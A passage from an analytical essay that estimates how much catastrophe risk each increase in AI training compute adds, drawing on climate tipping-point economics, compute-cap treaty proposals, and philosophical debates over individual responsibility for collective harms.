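The legacy also depends on how fast compute grows. If frontier compute grew fivefold a year from 10²⁶ FLOP, again with a two-year average delay, the legacy would be 3.6% on reaching 10²⁷ and 5.6% on reaching 10²⁸. Developers would reach new levels of compute before enough time had passed to establish that earlier levels were safe.

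The risk of triggering a catastrophe with the next run falls slightly, from 1.6% to 1.5% in the quiet-year case, because an earlier run may already have triggered one. Whether a large legacy justifies more caution or less depends on how much restraint can still limit the damage. When restraint does little, Liski and Salanié find that a planner who thinks a catastrophe is probably coming should enjoy the benefits of further growth while they last. When restraint would limit the damage, the planner should pull back, wait for the legacy to shrink, and perhaps resume later. For AI, a large legacy is therefore a reason to pause if a pause would help people contain models that already exist.

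*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) studies a tipping point that raises the probability of a catastrophe but doesn't guarantee one. Even then, surviving past actions gives some evidence that the tipping point lies further away.

If each run carries its own independent risk, past survival is weaker evidence of safety. Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. If each had carried an 8.7% chance of immediate catastrophe, there would still have been about a 5% chance that all 33 passed safely. At 1% each, that chance would have been 72%. The record is therefore evidence against very dangerous runs, but it can't distinguish a 1% risk per run from a 0.01% risk.

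If a training run had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it, so every observer sees a record without extinction, however dangerous the runs were. Some philosophers argue that this selection effect, called the anthropic shadow, leads people to underestimate extinction risks. On one version of this view, people should not treat their own survival as evidence. In the log-uniform example, they would keep the chance that a threshold exists at 20% and spread it over the three remaining factors of ten, so the next doubling would add 2.0% instead of 1.6%.

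The gap is wider for separate trials. Suppose someone initially assigns equal probability to a 5% risk per run and to no risk. After 33 safe runs, they would normally lower the probability of the 5% hypothesis to 16% and put the risk of the next run at 0.8%. Someone who ignores survival would still put it at 2.5%.

The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad story is a good reply to the extreme version of the selection problem. A prisoner who survives a volley from many marksmen could never have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. He existed before the shots and could have assigned probabilities to both outcomes, as people can before a training run. The selection problem also arises in full only for extinction, because a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave survivors who could record it.

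### Where the probabilities come from

The best-known probability distributions for the compute required come from Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, then both at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In a 2020 draft report, Cotra estimated how much compute it would take, with 2020 methods, to train a model that could transform the world economy. Her biological comparisons ranged from the computation in one human childhood, about 10²⁴ FLOP, to that of all evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Davidson's 2023 report on how quickly AI might overtake people used a central value of about 10³⁶ FLOP, also assuming 2020 methods.

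Neither distribution describes a danger threshold. Using one as F would require multiplying it by the chance that such a model causes a catastrophe, and assuming that no smaller model could. It would also require converting the figures to current methods. If efficiency has improved sixfold a year since 2020, Davidson's central value would be about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2026. If it has improved threefold a year, the value would be about 1.4 × 10³³ FLOP, or 64 times as high.

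Forecasters have since largely turned to extrapolating measured abilities, especially the length of the tasks that models can complete. This avoids comparisons with brains but produces dates, not amounts of compute. Converting a date into an amount of compute requires judging which ability would be dangerous and estimating how much compute it takes. According to the equations of Ho and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute lets a model complete tasks about four times as long. If danger began with tasks between 4 and 64 times as long as today's models can manage, reaching it through compute alone would take between 10 and 1,000 times as much compute. Someone who thought danger equally likely to begin within each doubling of task length in that range would then hold a log-uniform prior over compute.

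The results depend heavily on such judgements. The next table shows the results of the hazard formula for five priors. The last prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 10³⁰ FLOP with a standard deviation of a factor of ten.

| Chance that a threshold exists | Where it lies if it does | Doubling from 10²⁷ FLOP adds | Doubling from 10²⁸ FLOP adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Log-uniform, 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ | 1.6% | 1.7% |
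| 50% | Log-uniform, 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| 20% | Log-uniform, 10²⁶ to 10³⁶ | 0.61% | 0.63% |
| 20% | Uniform, 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 20% | Bell curve around 10³⁰ | 0.04% | 0.4% |

Four of the five priors assign a 20% chance to a threshold, yet their estimates of the risk from the first doubling differ by a factor of about 80. The near-constant risk per doubling depends on the log-uniform prior. With the bell curve, the second doubling is ten times as risky as the first. Climate scientists know far more about ice sheets than anyone knows about dangerous AI, yet *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points* (Titton, 2026) notes that it is hard to assign prior probabilities to many tipping points.

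### Climate policy with an unknown tipping point

Climate economists have used the hazard formula for years to calculate how much caution an unknown threshold justifies. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, added a tipping point to DICE, a standard model of the world economy and climate. In their main case, the tipping point is equally likely to lie at any temperature between the highest reached so far and 4.27°C of warming. If warming rises from T to T′ within that range, the probability of crossing the tipping point is:

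hazard = (T′ − T) / (4.27 − T)

In the model, the hazard is 3.1% for warming from 1.0 to 1.1°C and 7.9% for warming from 3.0 to 3.1°C. It rises because the planner learns that each temperature the world has passed through is safe, which leaves the remaining probability spread over a smaller range, as happens with compute.

In Lemoine and Traeger's model, extra emissions cause ordinary climate damage, make crossing a tipping point more likely, and can leave the world in a worse position if it does cross. One kind of tipping point they tested makes temperature more sensitive to carbon dioxide, and the other weakens the natural processes that remove the gas from the air. Without a tipping point, the best carbon tax for 2015 was about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The strongest version of the first kind raised it to $13.50, and the strongest version of the second raised it to $14. Peak warming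 fell from 3.3°C to 2.8°C in the strong sensitivity case.

The published version, *Watch Your Step* (2014), reports that the effect on the tax grows over time. In both versions the planner keeps accepting some risk, because emissions bring economic benefits and people can adapt to the altered climate. The same formula would justify much more restraint if crossing the threshold meant extinction, since nobody could adapt afterwards.

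### Why an uncertain threshold is a weak deterrent

In Lemoine and Traeger's model, a single planner controls the world's emissions, but no one controls all AI developers. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that separate decision-makers handle an unknown threshold badly.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, recruited 500 students in Magdeburg to play in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to buy poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, with up to ten available at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. The threshold was 150 chips in one version. In the others it was random, with an average of 150, and a computerised wheel drew it after everyone had bought their chips. Before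 buying, players proposed a target for the group and made a non-binding pledge.

We can calculate how uncertain the threshold must be before cooperation should break down. Suppose everyone else buys their share of expensive chips. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95, after the €0.05 return. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range w chips wide, the chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/w, so it is worth €15/w to its buyer. It pays for itself only if the range is narrower than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Beyond that width, each player does better by leaving the expensive chips to others, although the group would still gain from buying enough to be safe.

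| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain, the other six with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain, one with a chance of 7% | 18% |

Widening the range of possible thresholds from 10 chips to 20 was enough to destroy cooperation, even though the average threshold stayed the same. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that players cooperated even when they didn't know how bad a disaster would be, as long as they knew what would cause it.

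The result is weaker when the game is repeated. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds. Each started with $40 and lost 90% of what remained if the group paid too little. Groups had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss when they knew the threshold was $120, and 42% when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84 to $156 didn't help. Narrowing it to $108 to $132 raised the chance to 61%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Only a fifth of the groups with this narrower range paid the $132 that guaranteed safety, which would have cost each player about $2 more than aiming for the average threshold of $120.

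These players knew the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some studies find groups do worse when the odds for the threshold are unknown than when they are known, while others find no significant difference.

AI developers face much wider uncertainty than the students did. The widest range in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment ran from 100 to 200 chips, a factor of two, while the log-uniform prior above covers a factor of ten thousand. But the stakes are also much larger, and the dividing line of 15.8 chips rises in proportion to the loss. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the line would be 158 chips, and even the widest range would fall inside it. A developer that believed its next run might kill its own staff and customers could have enough reason to hold back despite great uncertainty, unlike one that expected others to bear the harm or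 doubted that a threshold existed. The experiments therefore suggest that a vague warning about some dangerous scale won't be enough to make developers cooperate, though they don't prove that cooperation will fail.

### Setting a cap without knowing the threshold

A government could decide how much added risk to tolerate and use the hazard formula to set a compute cap. Suppose the record is 10²⁷ FLOP and the government accepts an added risk of 1%. The cap would be about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the log-uniform prior and 5.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 33 times more, with the uniform prior. Two governments that tolerate the same added risk and both believe there is a 20% chance of a threshold could therefore set very different caps.

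Existing proposals don't calculate the cap this way. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI development above a limit that governments would negotiate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) reviews ways of stopping training runs beyond a "critical compute threshold", such as licensing data centres or controlling chip exports.

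*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft with specific numbers. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superhuman AI an extinction threat. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. Further training of an existing model could use no more than 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and they describe their numbers as guesses. They set the limit low because setting it too high could be disastrous.

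The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is very low, at one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Even gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, used about five times as much as the cap allows, according to Scher and colleagues. In the simplest threshold model, a cap at the current record would be enough, since the world has already survived runs that large, but it would be safe only if training methods did not improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap would match today's Grok 4 in less than six years. At the sixfold annual rate given by Ho and colleagues, it would take about three and a half years.

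For this reason the draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. They argue that even with a strict cap on compute, steady algorithmic improvement would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. Sudden advances could be worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2. If a new method made the limits look too generous, the head of the coalition's technical body could change them immediately for thirty days. Extending the change would require approval from both the United States and China.

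Enforcement depends on keeping any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) in a monitored facility. At their full theoretical speed, sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations, so a secret run above it would be very slow. The same chips could pass the lower limit of 10²² in about a week, which makes unapproved runs between the two limits harder to prevent.

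A cap on single runs offers less protection if the danger comes from the world's total compute or from repeated trials. The draft sets no limit on the number of runs below 10²² FLOP, and a coalition could approve any number of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Monitoring the runs would presumably catch some accidents that the cap alone would not.

Scher and colleagues also argue for stopping early because, once someone has trained a dangerous model, the coalition would have to police how people run it as well as how they train new ones. They acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will to adopt their plan, and that it gives up useful AI, imposes costs on industry and creates some risk of authoritarian abuse. They think a 10% chance of extinction justifies these drawbacks. The next doubling of compute adds a risk of only 1.6% on the log-uniform prior, so someone might accept their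 argument and still approve that doubling. Ten doublings in a row would take the record from 10²⁷ to about 10³⁰ FLOP, with a total risk of almost 16%.

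## Whether a contribution that probably changes nothing still counts

Under the log-uniform prior, a company that doubles the largest training run adds a 1.6% risk of catastrophe. Few people make decisions that large. Most contributions to AI development come from paying subscribers, employees who work on one part of a model, and investors who own a few shares. Each could plausibly claim that the risk would be the same without them. Philosophers have argued about this kind of claim for decades, mostly with examples from climate change and meat-eating.

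### The no-difference objection

In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) considers someone who drives a gas-guzzling SUV for fun. He surveys the moral principles that might forbid the drive and concludes that none obliges individuals to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions. One obstacle is causation. The American Philosophical Association's *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2016) describes a test on which a person's emissions cause a flood only if they are necessary and sufficient for it. One car's emissions aren't sufficient, and they aren't necessary if the flood would have happened without them.

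The test is too strict, since a match alone isn't sufficient for a fire, which also needs oxygen. But the objection relies only on the part about necessity. The objection's conclusion is also fairly modest, since Sinnott-Armstrong allows in *It's Not My Fault* that it is morally better not to waste fuel and that people may be justified in publicly condemning wasteful driving.

Derek Parfit's Harmless Torturers case, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), makes the objection hard to accept as a general rule. In the version in Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. A single switch adds too little current for the victim to notice, but all thousand together cause terrible pain. Every torturer can say that the victim would have felt the same without him. If that were an excuse, nobody would have wronged the victim.

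Kagan replies that at least one torturer must make a noticeable difference. If someone asked the victim after each switch whether he was in pain, he would say no at the start and yes at the end, so at least one switch must change his answer. The philosopher Julia Nefsky objects that this merely dismisses the sorites paradox, the ancient puzzle about how a heap of sand stops being a heap if it loses one grain at a time.

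In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden avoids the puzzle by asking how much pain the victim feels, not whether he is in pain. If each state were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be as painful as the first. So some switches must increase the pain, even if the victim can't tell which.

### Kagan's expected-value argument

Kagan defends consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. His main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases change nothing, but about one in 25 triggers an order. For a customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold:

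expected harm = (1/25) × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

If a crate held 144 chickens, each purchase would have a 1 in 144 chance of triggering an order for 144, so its expected effect would still be one chicken. The customer doesn't need to know the size of the crate to work this out. In general, if one contribution in n triggers a harm of size n, each contribution has an expected harm of one.

Kagan then corrects a simplification. If 67 people buy chickens in a day, the butcher orders two crates, as he would have if only 66 had come. Even the person who bought the 50th chicken made no difference, because someone else would have bought it. But if exactly 50 people come, all 50 make a difference, because the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer if any of them had stayed away. A purchase therefore makes a difference if and only if the day's total is a multiple of 25. A customer with no information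 about the total should put the chance of that at 1 in 25, so the expected harm stays the same.

The argument requires thresholds at which harm occurs, and each threshold must trigger about as many harms as there are contributions between thresholds. A 1-in-n chance of n harms must be as bad as one certain harm. The contributor must also have no special information about how close the total is to a threshold. Kagan accepts that the argument can fail when the contributor has such information. If a reliable caller tells the customer that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, the expected harm of a 67th purchase is zero, and consequentialism has no objection to it.

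Kagan rejects equal shares as a moral measure, although one chicken per purchase looks like an equal share of the total harm. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. An equal split credits each with five lives, which would seem to justify the fifth person in helping there instead of saving one other person elsewhere, even though the fifth person's help added nothing.

### Buffers, timing and the real odds

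Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks people usually know enough to rule out a 1-in-n chance of making a difference. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month. Richard sells between 14,000 and 16,000 to customers and the rest to a neighbour, who burns them in his stove. If customers ever bought more than 18,000, Richard would print 25,000 the next month.

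Crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts, but a buyer who knows the sales record can be almost certain that the total won't be exactly 18,001. If monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that one more purchase crosses the threshold is about 1 in 80 billion. The expected effect of that purchase is then 0.00000006 shirts instead of one.

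Real supply chains contain similar buffers. Wholesalers sell surplus meat for dog food, and power stations can't detect that one household has turned off its lights. Budolfson argues that the buffers don't have to be large as long as they are reliable. He adds that even a purchase the buffers didn't absorb might have little effect, because a one-cent change in the price of cattle barely alters how many animals ranchers raise.

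Hedden replies that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them. If crossing a threshold then has a larger effect, that can offset the lower probability of crossing one. He adds that slightly lower profits may not shrink this year's herd, but they discourage some people from entering the business and leave existing ranchers with less to invest. Richard's customer knows both the sales record and the threshold, whereas Hedden doubts that even industry experts could locate the thresholds in the global meat market. The purchase can also be wrong with a much smaller expected effect, since if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of 100 meals, an expected effect of a hundredth of a chicken is enough.

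Budolfson seems right that the 1-in-n chance doesn't follow from the structure of the problem alone. Hedden concedes this, and also that his reply would fail if producers deliberately set their thresholds away from expected demand. But in a large market with many independent producers, nobody controls total output, so Hedden's account of the long run looks more convincing.

In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky reports another argument from Budolfson, based on the continuous growth of emissions. If a Sunday drive pushes global emissions over a threshold, other people's emissions would have done so a moment later. The philosopher John Broome answers that weather is chaotic, so a fraction of a second could affect where a storm hits. Nefsky points out that such a change is as likely to reduce the damage as to increase it. She thinks a better reply is that global emissions may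 peak. If they peaked exactly at a threshold, each drive would have made a difference, though that is very unlikely.

The timing argument also applies to compute. Suppose someone's money enlarges a training run by one part in a million, and the run would otherwise have equalled the record of 10²⁷ FLOP. On the log-uniform prior, this raises the chance of catastrophe by about 2.3 in 100 million. If the catastrophe would kill 830 million people, that is 19 expected deaths, compared with about 0.17 on the uniform prior.

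But if frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, training runs would reach the slightly larger size about 20 seconds later anyway. The estimate of 19 deaths makes sense only if this is the last frontier run, for instance because governments agree to stop. Otherwise the money mostly brings a catastrophe forward by 20 seconds.

Nefsky has a separate objection to expected-value reasoning. In one example, Ms Lavish drives an SUV for pleasure most Sundays and often flies abroad, while Ms Green lives in a tiny flat, barely travels, and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If one hiking trip produces the same emissions and the same benefit as one joyride, the two have equal expected value, so expected-value reasoning implies that both trips are wrong or neither is. Yet most people would criticise only Lavish. Nefsky concludes that the duty to refrain is what Kant called an imperfect duty,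 which requires people to refrain often enough but not on every occasion.

### Helping and complicity

Nefsky also rejects an assumption behind the objection, that an act can help bring something about only if it makes a difference. Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, points to voters in large elections. Many vote because they think it helps their candidate get elected, though they don't expect the result to depend on one ballot.

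Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* sets out Nefsky's exact condition for when an act could help bring about an outcome. If the act could be part of what causes the outcome, it could help if and only if, at the time of the act, the outcome might fail to occur at least partly because there were too few such acts.

A driver who pays a parking meter for the hours after six o'clock, when parking is free, fails this test. A police officer sees time on the meter and doesn't write a ticket, but an empty meter couldn't have led to a ticket at that hour. A person who contributes a pint in Parfit's Drops of Water case passes. Ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart that goes to ten thousand thirsty people in a desert. One pint gives each thirsty person only a drop, but they might stay thirsty because too few people contribute.

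Fanciullo tests this account by replacing the other 9,999 donors with one machine that releases either all their water or none. The thirst could continue for lack of water, yet adding the last pint seems pointless. Nefsky could reply that a machine doesn't act, so the failure wouldn't be due to a lack of acts. But that reply implies there would also be no reason to contribute alongside thousands of separate machines, each as likely to release its pint as a human donor, even if everyone else on Earth would die without enough water. Fanciullo finds it implausible that the value of a pint depends on whether people or machines supply the others.

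Nefsky explains how someone can have a reason to act without any chance of making a difference. Her condition for helping also doesn't measure how much each person helps, so we can't use it to calculate how many percentage points of risk to attribute to a contribution.

Kutz (2010), in *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, warns that individual accountability disappears if people answer only for the effects they produce themselves, because the most serious harms of modern life are collective. Under his alternative, the complicity principle, people are accountable for the harm a group causes when they intentionally take part, whatever difference they personally make. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* discusses the airmen who bombed Dresden in the Second World War. One airman may not have changed the number of deaths, but he would be morally defective if he didn't care what happened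 because of that.

Lawson (2013) extends Kutz's principle to people who knowingly participate in a collective harm. The principle is harder to apply to customers. Katz doubts that buying something counts as joining a group action, though he argues that a purchase can contribute causally even when other causes are more than enough to produce the harm. Budolfson thinks that a purchase with no expected effect on a company's revenue can't be expected to benefit the company, which weakens the case for calling the customer complicit.

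Nefsky doubts that theories like Kutz's can avoid the question of effects. Someone who asks what the point of abstaining is wants to know what it would achieve, and a rule against taking part doesn't answer that. Her criticism weakens Kutz's principle more as a guide to what people should do than as an account of whom to blame afterwards.

### Developers, employees, investors and customers

Developers can't plausibly claim that their contributions are too small to matter. Only a handful of companies can start a frontier training run, and each run is a single large decision. If the largest run determines the danger, the company that doubles the compute record adds the whole 1.6%, with no supply chain to absorb it. A developer might still argue that other companies' systems would be enough to cause the catastrophe, or that a competitor would train the same model. Those arguments concern what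 other companies do, so a run ten times larger would make them no stronger or weaker.

An employee who decides whether a test environment is secure may affect the risk of an entire run, while one of many engineers improving a model's speed is closer to the classic cases. Kutz's principle applies to both because they intentionally work with others on the same project. The comparison with Dresden is limited because the airmen meant to destroy the city, whereas most AI employees presumably hope that no catastrophe will happen. Lawson's wider principle covers these employees more easily if they know about the danger, though they are then knowingly taking part in creating a risk, which may never lead to harm.

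Investors vary just as widely in how much difference they make. A funding round might fail without one investor who supplies billions of dollars. A person who buys a few existing shares on the stock market pays the previous owner, so the company receives nothing directly.

Customers are the most similar to Kagan's chicken buyers. Suppose an AI company spends all of its revenue on chips, which it buys in clusters costing $1 billion each. A $20 payment then has a 1 in 50 million chance of triggering the purchase of another cluster, so it adds an expected $20 of chip spending. Cash reserves and money from investors, who care more about future revenue than this month's, make this less certain. But Hedden's point about the long run applies here too, since a company that earns less will find it harder to raise money later. One payment could even lead to more than $20 of extra spending if investors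 value a company at many times its revenue.

### The price of offsetting a subscription

The writer Michael Dickens has tried to put a number on a customer's contribution. In a model based on 2025 figures, he assumed that paying an AI company brings a dangerous system slightly closer. He then estimated how much a customer would have to donate to AI safety charities to cancel the harm:

donation per $1 = revenue multiple × fraction raised × (cost of cancelling all the harm / industry spending)

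The revenue multiple is the amount that each dollar of revenue adds to a company's valuation. Dickens used 7, a typical figure for start-ups in 2025. He assumed companies raise and spend 5% to 20% of their valuation, so an extra dollar of revenue leads to $0.35 to $1.40 of extra spending.

He estimated the industry's 2026 spending at $66 billion, based on the funds that OpenAI ($40 billion), Anthropic ($13 billion) and xAI (perhaps $10 billion) raised in 2025. He assumed that these companies account for half of all spending and that the money lasts 18 months. Those assumptions actually give $84 billion a year, which would lower the donation by about a fifth.

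To estimate the cost of cancelling the harm, Dickens started from current spending on AI safety, which he put at $30 million to $100 million a year. He guessed that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough, or $300 million to $10 billion. The table shows what his formula gives for several combinations, using his figure of $66 billion.

| Revenue multiple | Fraction raised | Cost of cancelling the harm | Donation per $1 |
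|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5% | $0.3 billion | $0.002 |
| 7 | 12.5% | $3.6 billion | $0.05 |
| 7 | 20% | $10 billion | $0.21 |
| 36 | 20% | $10 billion | $1.09 |

The multiple of 36 in the last row is what investors paid for Anthropic in its funding round of September 2025.

Dickens ran the model with a range of values for the uncertain inputs. The median donation was $0.06 per dollar spent, but the mean was $0.87. For a $20 monthly subscription, the median comes to about $1.20 and the mean to about $17. The mean is much higher because the formula multiplies uncertain numbers. Donations can't fall below zero, but a few combinations of high inputs produce very large ones, which raise the mean and barely affect the median.

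The revenue multiple probably accounts for much of the gap. With a multiple of 7, even the highest values in Dickens's other ranges give only $0.21. The cost of cancelling the harm also matters a lot, since its highest value is 33 times its lowest, while the highest value for the fraction raised is only four times its lowest. Even the $1.09 in the last row of the table is too low to explain the mean. Half of the results are at or below $0.06, so if none exceeded $1.09, the mean could be no higher than about $0.58. The model must therefore include some inputs outside the ranges in the table.

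Expected harm is a mean, so someone who accepts Kagan's reasoning should use the mean estimate, $0.87. But that figure depends on the extreme inputs, which have the least evidence behind them. The median is less sensitive to those inputs, but it doesn't reflect the size of the harm in the unlikely cases that account for most of a subscription's expected harm.

Dickens's formula also relies on a version of Kagan's assumption. By dividing extra spending by total spending, it treats the harm of one more dollar as equal to the average harm per dollar. Budolfson would question whether investors notice a single subscription. The same doubt applies to the $17 donation meant to cancel the harm, which is also tiny and probably changes nothing. Oddly, the formula also implies that if the industry spent ten times as much, the required donation would fall by 90%, unless cancelling the harm became more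 expensive too, as it presumably would.

Dickens says he has no idea what it would cost to cancel the harm, and he calls the assumption that money alone could make AI safe clearly false. He adds that a particular donation might do more or less good than the average dollar spent on safety, and that paying Anthropic might even reduce the risk if it is the least dangerous of the companies. He is also unsure whether it is acceptable to do harm and then pay to offset it. He still decided to donate an extra $240 a year, one dollar for every dollar he spends on Claude, Anthropic's model.

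## How the risks of several developers combine

Whether a developer's rivals would cause the catastrophe anyway depends on how the developers' risks combine.

### Independent risks

Suppose developer i would cause a catastrophe with probability pᵢ if it were the only developer. If the risks are independent, meaning that one developer's failure is no evidence about another's, they combine like the repeated trials considered earlier, except that each developer can have a different probability. The ecosystem risk, or total risk from all developers' systems together, is then:

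ecosystem risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A developer's leave-one-out risk is the amount by which this total would fall if that developer disappeared and the others carried on unchanged. Its disappearance prevents a catastrophe only if it would have caused one and nobody else would have:

leave-one-out risk of developer i = pᵢ × (chance that no other developer causes a catastrophe)

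With three developers at 10% each, the ecosystem risk is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Each developer's leave-one-out risk is 0.1 × 0.9², or 8.1 percentage points, and the three add up to 24.3. The remaining 2.8 points come from futures in which more than one developer would cause a catastrophe (exactly two in 2.7% of futures, all three in 0.1%). The catastrophe is overdetermined in those futures, meaning several causes are each enough to produce it, so it still happens if one is removed. By contrast, the differences in the earlier case of the pathogen and the laboratory added up to more than the total because that catastrophe needed both companies.

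The gap is negligible when the risks are small and enormous when they are large:

| Risk of each of three developers | Ecosystem risk | Leave-one-out risk of each | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97% | 0.98 points | 2.94 points |
| 10% | 27.1% | 8.1 points | 24.3 points |
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 37.5 points |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.9 points | 2.7 points |

A developer's leave-one-out risk can therefore fall because every developer has become more dangerous. If three developers relax their standards and each one's risk of causing a catastrophe rises from 50% to 90%, each one's leave-one-out risk drops from 12.5 percentage points to 0.9, although catastrophe is now almost certain. The lower figure is not evidence that a developer is safer, because the drop comes from its rivals' increased risk.

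Adding developers one at a time accounts for the total risk. If three developers each independently have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the first adds 10 percentage points, the second 9 and the third 8.1, for a total of 27.1%. But this method assigns identical developers different shares of the risk depending on the order in which they are added, a problem the Shapley value is designed to avoid.

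### Shared technology

Suppose instead that all three developers use the same technology. It has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and if it is, every developer's system causes a catastrophe. Each developer's own risk is still 10%, but the ecosystem risk is now also 10%. All three leave-one-out figures are zero because removing any one developer would leave the ecosystem risk at 10%, even though removing all three would eliminate it.

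For an intermediate case, suppose there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw that makes all three systems fail. If there is no such flaw, each developer still has an independent 5.26% chance of failing for its own reasons, which keeps its overall risk at 10%. Then:

ecosystem risk = 1 − 0.95 × 0.9474³ ≈ 19.2%

leave-one-out risk = 0.95 × 0.0526 × 0.9474² ≈ 4.5 points

| | Independent | Partly shared | Fully shared |
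|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem risk | 27.1% | 19.2% | 10% |
| Leave-one-out risk of each | 8.1 points | 4.5 points | 0 |
| Chance that all three fail | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, correlation lowers the total risk, because the failures tend to occur in the same futures. Correlation raises the total risk if a single safe system could contain the others, because a catastrophe then requires all three systems to fail. The last row gives the total risk in this case, which is far higher when the systems share a flaw. If the failures are independent, removing a developer would raise this risk from 0.1% to 1%, since only two systems would have to fail.

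Nobody can measure how strongly catastrophic failures correlate, but researchers have measured how strongly ordinary mistakes do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models from different companies, which suggests that the leading developers' systems may be the least independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, perhaps because the three companies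 use overlapping training data and similar methods.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that any such measurement depends on what the researcher expects independent models to do. Assuming that they pick wrong answers at random can exaggerate the correlation, because a question with one tempting wrong answer would lead even unrelated models to agree. A wrong answer on a test is also very different from an escape or an attack. Still, the evidence makes it hard to treat three companies as three independent trials. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

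### When the first system decides the outcome

An example from an online forum combines independent and shared elements. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone. By that point, each has only a 10% chance of having aligned its system well enough that it won't. Each is equally likely to get there first, and the first system settles the matter, because an aligned one would stop dangerous systems from arising later. The risk is therefore 90% of the chance that anyone gets there:

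| Developers | Chance that at least one gets there | Total risk | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

One developer alone creates about four fifths of the risk that three create together. With three developers, removing any one would lower the total by 2.88 points. This is its leave-one-out risk, and it is less than a tenth of the 29.76 points each developer would get in an equal split.

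The result changes if the developers differ. Suppose the third has a 50% chance of aligning its system and the other two still have 10%. The total risk is then 76.1%, so the third developer lowers it by about 10 points. A company that considers itself more careful than its rivals could use this argument to justify joining the race, provided that its care doesn't slow it down and its joining doesn't make the others hurry.

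The example also treats the three developers' chances of reaching the dangerous level as independent, though if one can build such a system, its rivals probably can too. If either all of them reached it or none did, the risk would be 72% for any number of developers. The example also leaves out agreements to stop, which become harder to reach as the number of parties grows. Most importantly, it keeps the chance of successful alignment at 10% no matter how many developers are competing. If the third developer's arrival cut that chance to 5% for everyone, the total risk would be 94.2%, and the arrival would have added 7.8 percentage points instead of 2.9.

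### How rivals change each other's precautions

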